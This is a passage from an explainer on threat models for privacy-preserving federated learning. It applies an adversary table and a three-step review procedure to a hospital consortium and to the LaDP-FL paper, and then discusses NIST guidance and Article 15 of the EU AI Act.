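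This claim does not cover the model's accuracy or facts about a whole hospital. A patient treated at two of the hospitals has a weaker guarantee, with ε = 4 by the simplest rule.

### Evidence and reasons to reopen the document

Each row needs a test that could prove it wrong, and the consortium should decide in advance which events will make it revise the document.

| Adversary | Evidence that would test the row | Events that reopen it |
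|---|---|---|
| University and colluding hospitals | A tester makes the coordinator send two lists of survivors, then two different models; honest hospitals must stop | A hospital joins, leaves or changes owner |
| Cloud company | The same test from a cloud administrator's account, and a restart at the second provider | A new provider |
| Poisoning hospital | One hospital, with permission, plants a backdoor in a trial run | A new published attack, or a cluster of unexplained wrong diagnoses |
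| Network attacker | A recording of the traffic, and a drill that cuts seven connections | A stolen key, or a new proxy that decrypts traffic |
| Intruder in a hospital | A penetration test at each hospital | A break-in at any of them |
| Software supplier | An independent build that matches the installed program | Every new release |
| Key authority | A comparison of its certificates with the list of 20 hospitals | A certificate for an unknown party |
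| Users of the model | Membership inference against invented patients | More rounds, or another model trained on the same patients |

For the last test, the consortium adds an invented patient to half of a series of trial runs, and testers try to tell which runs included that patient. At ε = 2, an attack that wrongly flags 1 per cent of the runs without the patient can correctly flag at most about 7.4 per cent of the runs with the patient. If it flags 30 per cent of them over many runs, there is a mistake in the noise or the accounting. A rate below the limit is weaker evidence that the protection works, because a better attack might exceed it.

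Some events that reopen the threat model look like routine administration. If four more hospitals join and t stays at 14, the limit on colluders falls from seven to three. If one company buys eight of the original 20 hospitals, its management and the university could together break the protocol. Training a second model on the same patients with the same settings would raise their total ε to 4.

### The same design on a million phones

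Suppose a company uses the same design for a health app with a million users and puts the phones into groups of 20 with t = 14. The first row fails because the company chooses each group and may be able to put eight fake phones in it, one more than the limit of seven. The hospitals could rely on that limit because they knew every member, but the company would have to prove that it keeps out fake phones and selects the groups at random.

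Several exclusions also no longer have a party responsible for them. The app's maker writes the software and runs the coordinator, and few users could check a new release themselves. If the maker also certifies the keys, no independent authority remains. The threat model must now cover poisoning, because contracts no longer bind the participants and the keyboard group could afford phones equal to 2 per cent of the user base. The phones would have to prove that their hidden updates are within a norm bound, but such a bound offers little protection from tailored attacks.

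The network row still works, although seven phones that lose wi-fi can now stop a group's round. The row for the published model works if honest phones add the right amount of noise and the guarantee covers everything one phone contributes.

### The same design on volunteers' computers

Next, suppose the hospitals lack computing power and send their training data to volunteers' machines. Every privacy row then fails, because the volunteers can read the records. Secure aggregation would hide each volunteer's update from the university, but the update contains none of the volunteer's private data. Adding noise to the model cannot protect the records either, because the volunteers already have them.

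Trusted execution environments would not fix the design, because the volunteers have physical access to the hardware. The consortium could use volunteers only for data that anyone may see. It would then mainly claim that the volunteers did the work correctly, and would support that claim by recomputing their results. Only the network row would stay largely as it was in the original model.

### A procedure for judging a threat model

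A reader can check someone else's threat model in three steps.

1. Match each claim to an adversary. Ask whom the claimed protection is useful against, and check that this adversary is in scope.
2. Match each adversary in scope to a proof or an experiment. The adversary there should have the same position, knowledge and number of colluders as in the threat model.
3. Match each exclusion to a responsible party. Someone must be able to deal with the excluded attack and have agreed to do so.

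The hospital table passes the third step only if the health ministry and the others named have accepted their roles. Until the consortium has run its tests, only the proofs support the second step, and they do not show that the software is correct.

### Applying the procedure to LaDP-FL

*LaDP-FL* (Li, Gui and colleagues, 2026) proposes local layer-wise differential privacy for federated learning. Participants add noise to their models before uploading them, and the amount varies by layer. A layer gets no noise if the norm of its weights is below a threshold. The other layers get less noise the more they differ from the same layer in the global model, down to a fixed minimum.

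Li and colleagues want to avoid losing accuracy by adding equal noise everywhere. They argue that layers with small weights contribute little to predictions, so an attacker would struggle to extract anything useful from them. They also argue that someone who sees only the global model would struggle to recover a participant's layer that differs greatly from the global version.

The first step of the procedure reveals a mismatch between the threat model and the advantage claimed for the method. In the threat model, the server is "fully trusted" and a malicious server is out of scope. The adversary is a semi-honest participant who tries to reconstruct other participants' data. Yet the advantage Li and colleagues claim over noise added by the server is that the server cannot analyse the participants' models. They acknowledge that noise added by the server already prevents participants from inferring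 one another's information.

A trusted server could also give the same formal bound against other participants with less noise. Each round of the experiments has ten participants, so the noise would be about 3.2 (√10) times smaller if they were weighted equally. Li and colleagues compare their method with six others but do not describe any of them as adding noise at the server.

The threat model has some justification, since Li and colleagues follow earlier work on attacks by curious participants, and assuming a trusted server lets them study this attack separately. Local noise could also limit the damage if an intruder later broke into the server. But the server receives each participant's own model, including the layers without noise, so the argument that relies on an attacker seeing only the global model would no longer apply.

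The layers without noise also undermine the formal guarantee. Suppose a weight in such a layer is 0.013 if a patient's record is in the data and 0.012 if it is not. Anyone who sees the weight and knows both values can tell whether the record is in the data, however much noise the other layers contain. In the formula that Li and colleagues use to track privacy loss, ε is proportional to 1/σ, so it becomes infinite when σ is zero. If all ten participants leave the same layer without noise, that layer of the global model also has no noise, and the guarantee fails even against a curious participant.

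The stated privacy level applies to a single round, with δ = 0.02. A participant with 500 records could publish ten of them at random in every round and still satisfy that δ. Over 400 rounds, the server selects each participant about 40 times, which gives a total δ of 0.8 by the simplest accounting rule. More careful accounting would give a much better figure for the layers with noise, but it cannot improve the figure for the layers without noise.

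The second step gives a better result for the curious participant. The experiments had 100 participants, one of which used a generative adversarial network, a system that learns to produce realistic images, to imitate a class of images that only the others held. Li and colleagues scored the results by Fréchet Inception Distance, where a higher score means that the images are less like the real ones. At ε = 0.2, the results for the private classes were:

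| Protection | Birds (CIFAR-10) | Handwritten 5s (FEMNIST) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8 | 24.4 |
| Equal noise in every layer | 144.6 | 83.1 |
| LaDP-FL | 147.2 | 93.8 |

LaDP-FL therefore hindered this attack at least as well as equal noise did, although the difference for birds is small and each figure averages only three runs. The score compares whole sets of images, so it cannot show whether the attacker recovered one person's image. Li and colleagues did not test colluding participants or membership inference, although they mention membership inference as a danger.

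The LaDP-FL paper also reports an average relative accuracy gain of 102.99 per cent over other private methods. This average includes a test where accuracy rose from 1.23 to 15.69 per cent. The average gain over the strongest competitor was 6.1 per cent. These comparisons use the same nominal ε for every method, which favours LaDP-FL if some of its layers have no protection.

For the third step, Li and colleagues do not say who would ensure that the server is trustworthy. If the hospital consortium used LaDP-FL, someone would have to vouch for both the university and the cloud company. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the method makes one kind of image reconstruction harder for a single curious participant.

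### Guidance from NIST and the UK government

In December 2023, NIST and the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (later renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit) began a joint series of posts on privacy-preserving federated learning. The posts explain the subject and have no legal force.

NIST's *Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, an interview with winners of a UK–US prize competition, defines a threat model by the kinds of attackers a system can defend against, and notes that some systems assume attackers will only eavesdrop. An earlier NIST post on privacy attacks warns that federated learning alone does not fully protect privacy during training, and describes defences that hide individual updates from the organisation that combines them. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated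 Learning* (2024) adds that a complete system must also protect the trained model.

The hospital design follows this advice by combining secure aggregation with differential privacy. LaDP-FL does not hide individual models from the server, so a project that adopts it would need another mechanism to hide them or a good reason to trust the server.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets security requirements for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Developers must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks such as data poisoning, model poisoning and confidentiality attacks.

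The Article uses "model poisoning" to mean tampering with pre-trained components. In research on federated learning, the term usually means forging updates, which the Article does not name. Its general requirement may still cover forged updates, because they can alter a system's outputs. It is unclear whether a participating hospital counts as an "unauthorised third party", but an outsider who has broken into the hospital clearly does, and could send the same update.

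The university therefore cannot simply declare poisoning out of scope if it puts the model into service as a high-risk system. The phrase "where appropriate" gives the university some choice of measures, but it should record the reasons for its choice. It could test each version for backdoors before release and keep earlier versions to fall back on. For confidentiality attacks, it could cite the noise the hospitals add and the results of the membership tests.

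*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Article into questions for developers, some of which also suit the hospital case. One is whether the developer securely collects logs and data so that it can analyse a poisoning incident afterwards. Secure aggregation makes this difficult because the university never sees an individual update. Each hospital could keep its own updates and send the university a hash of each update combined with a secret random number. After an incident, an auditor could ask for the originals and check that nobody had replaced them.

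The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, which include the medical-device rules. The later date would apply to the hospitals' model if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment. A system already in service by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Public hospitals should check whether this deadline applies to them.

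By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where equivalent product rules can limit the AI Act's requirements, including those in Article 15. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports a separate proposal to move medical devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where Article 15 does not apply directly. Either could change the requirements, so the consortium should add both to its list of events that require a review of the threat model.
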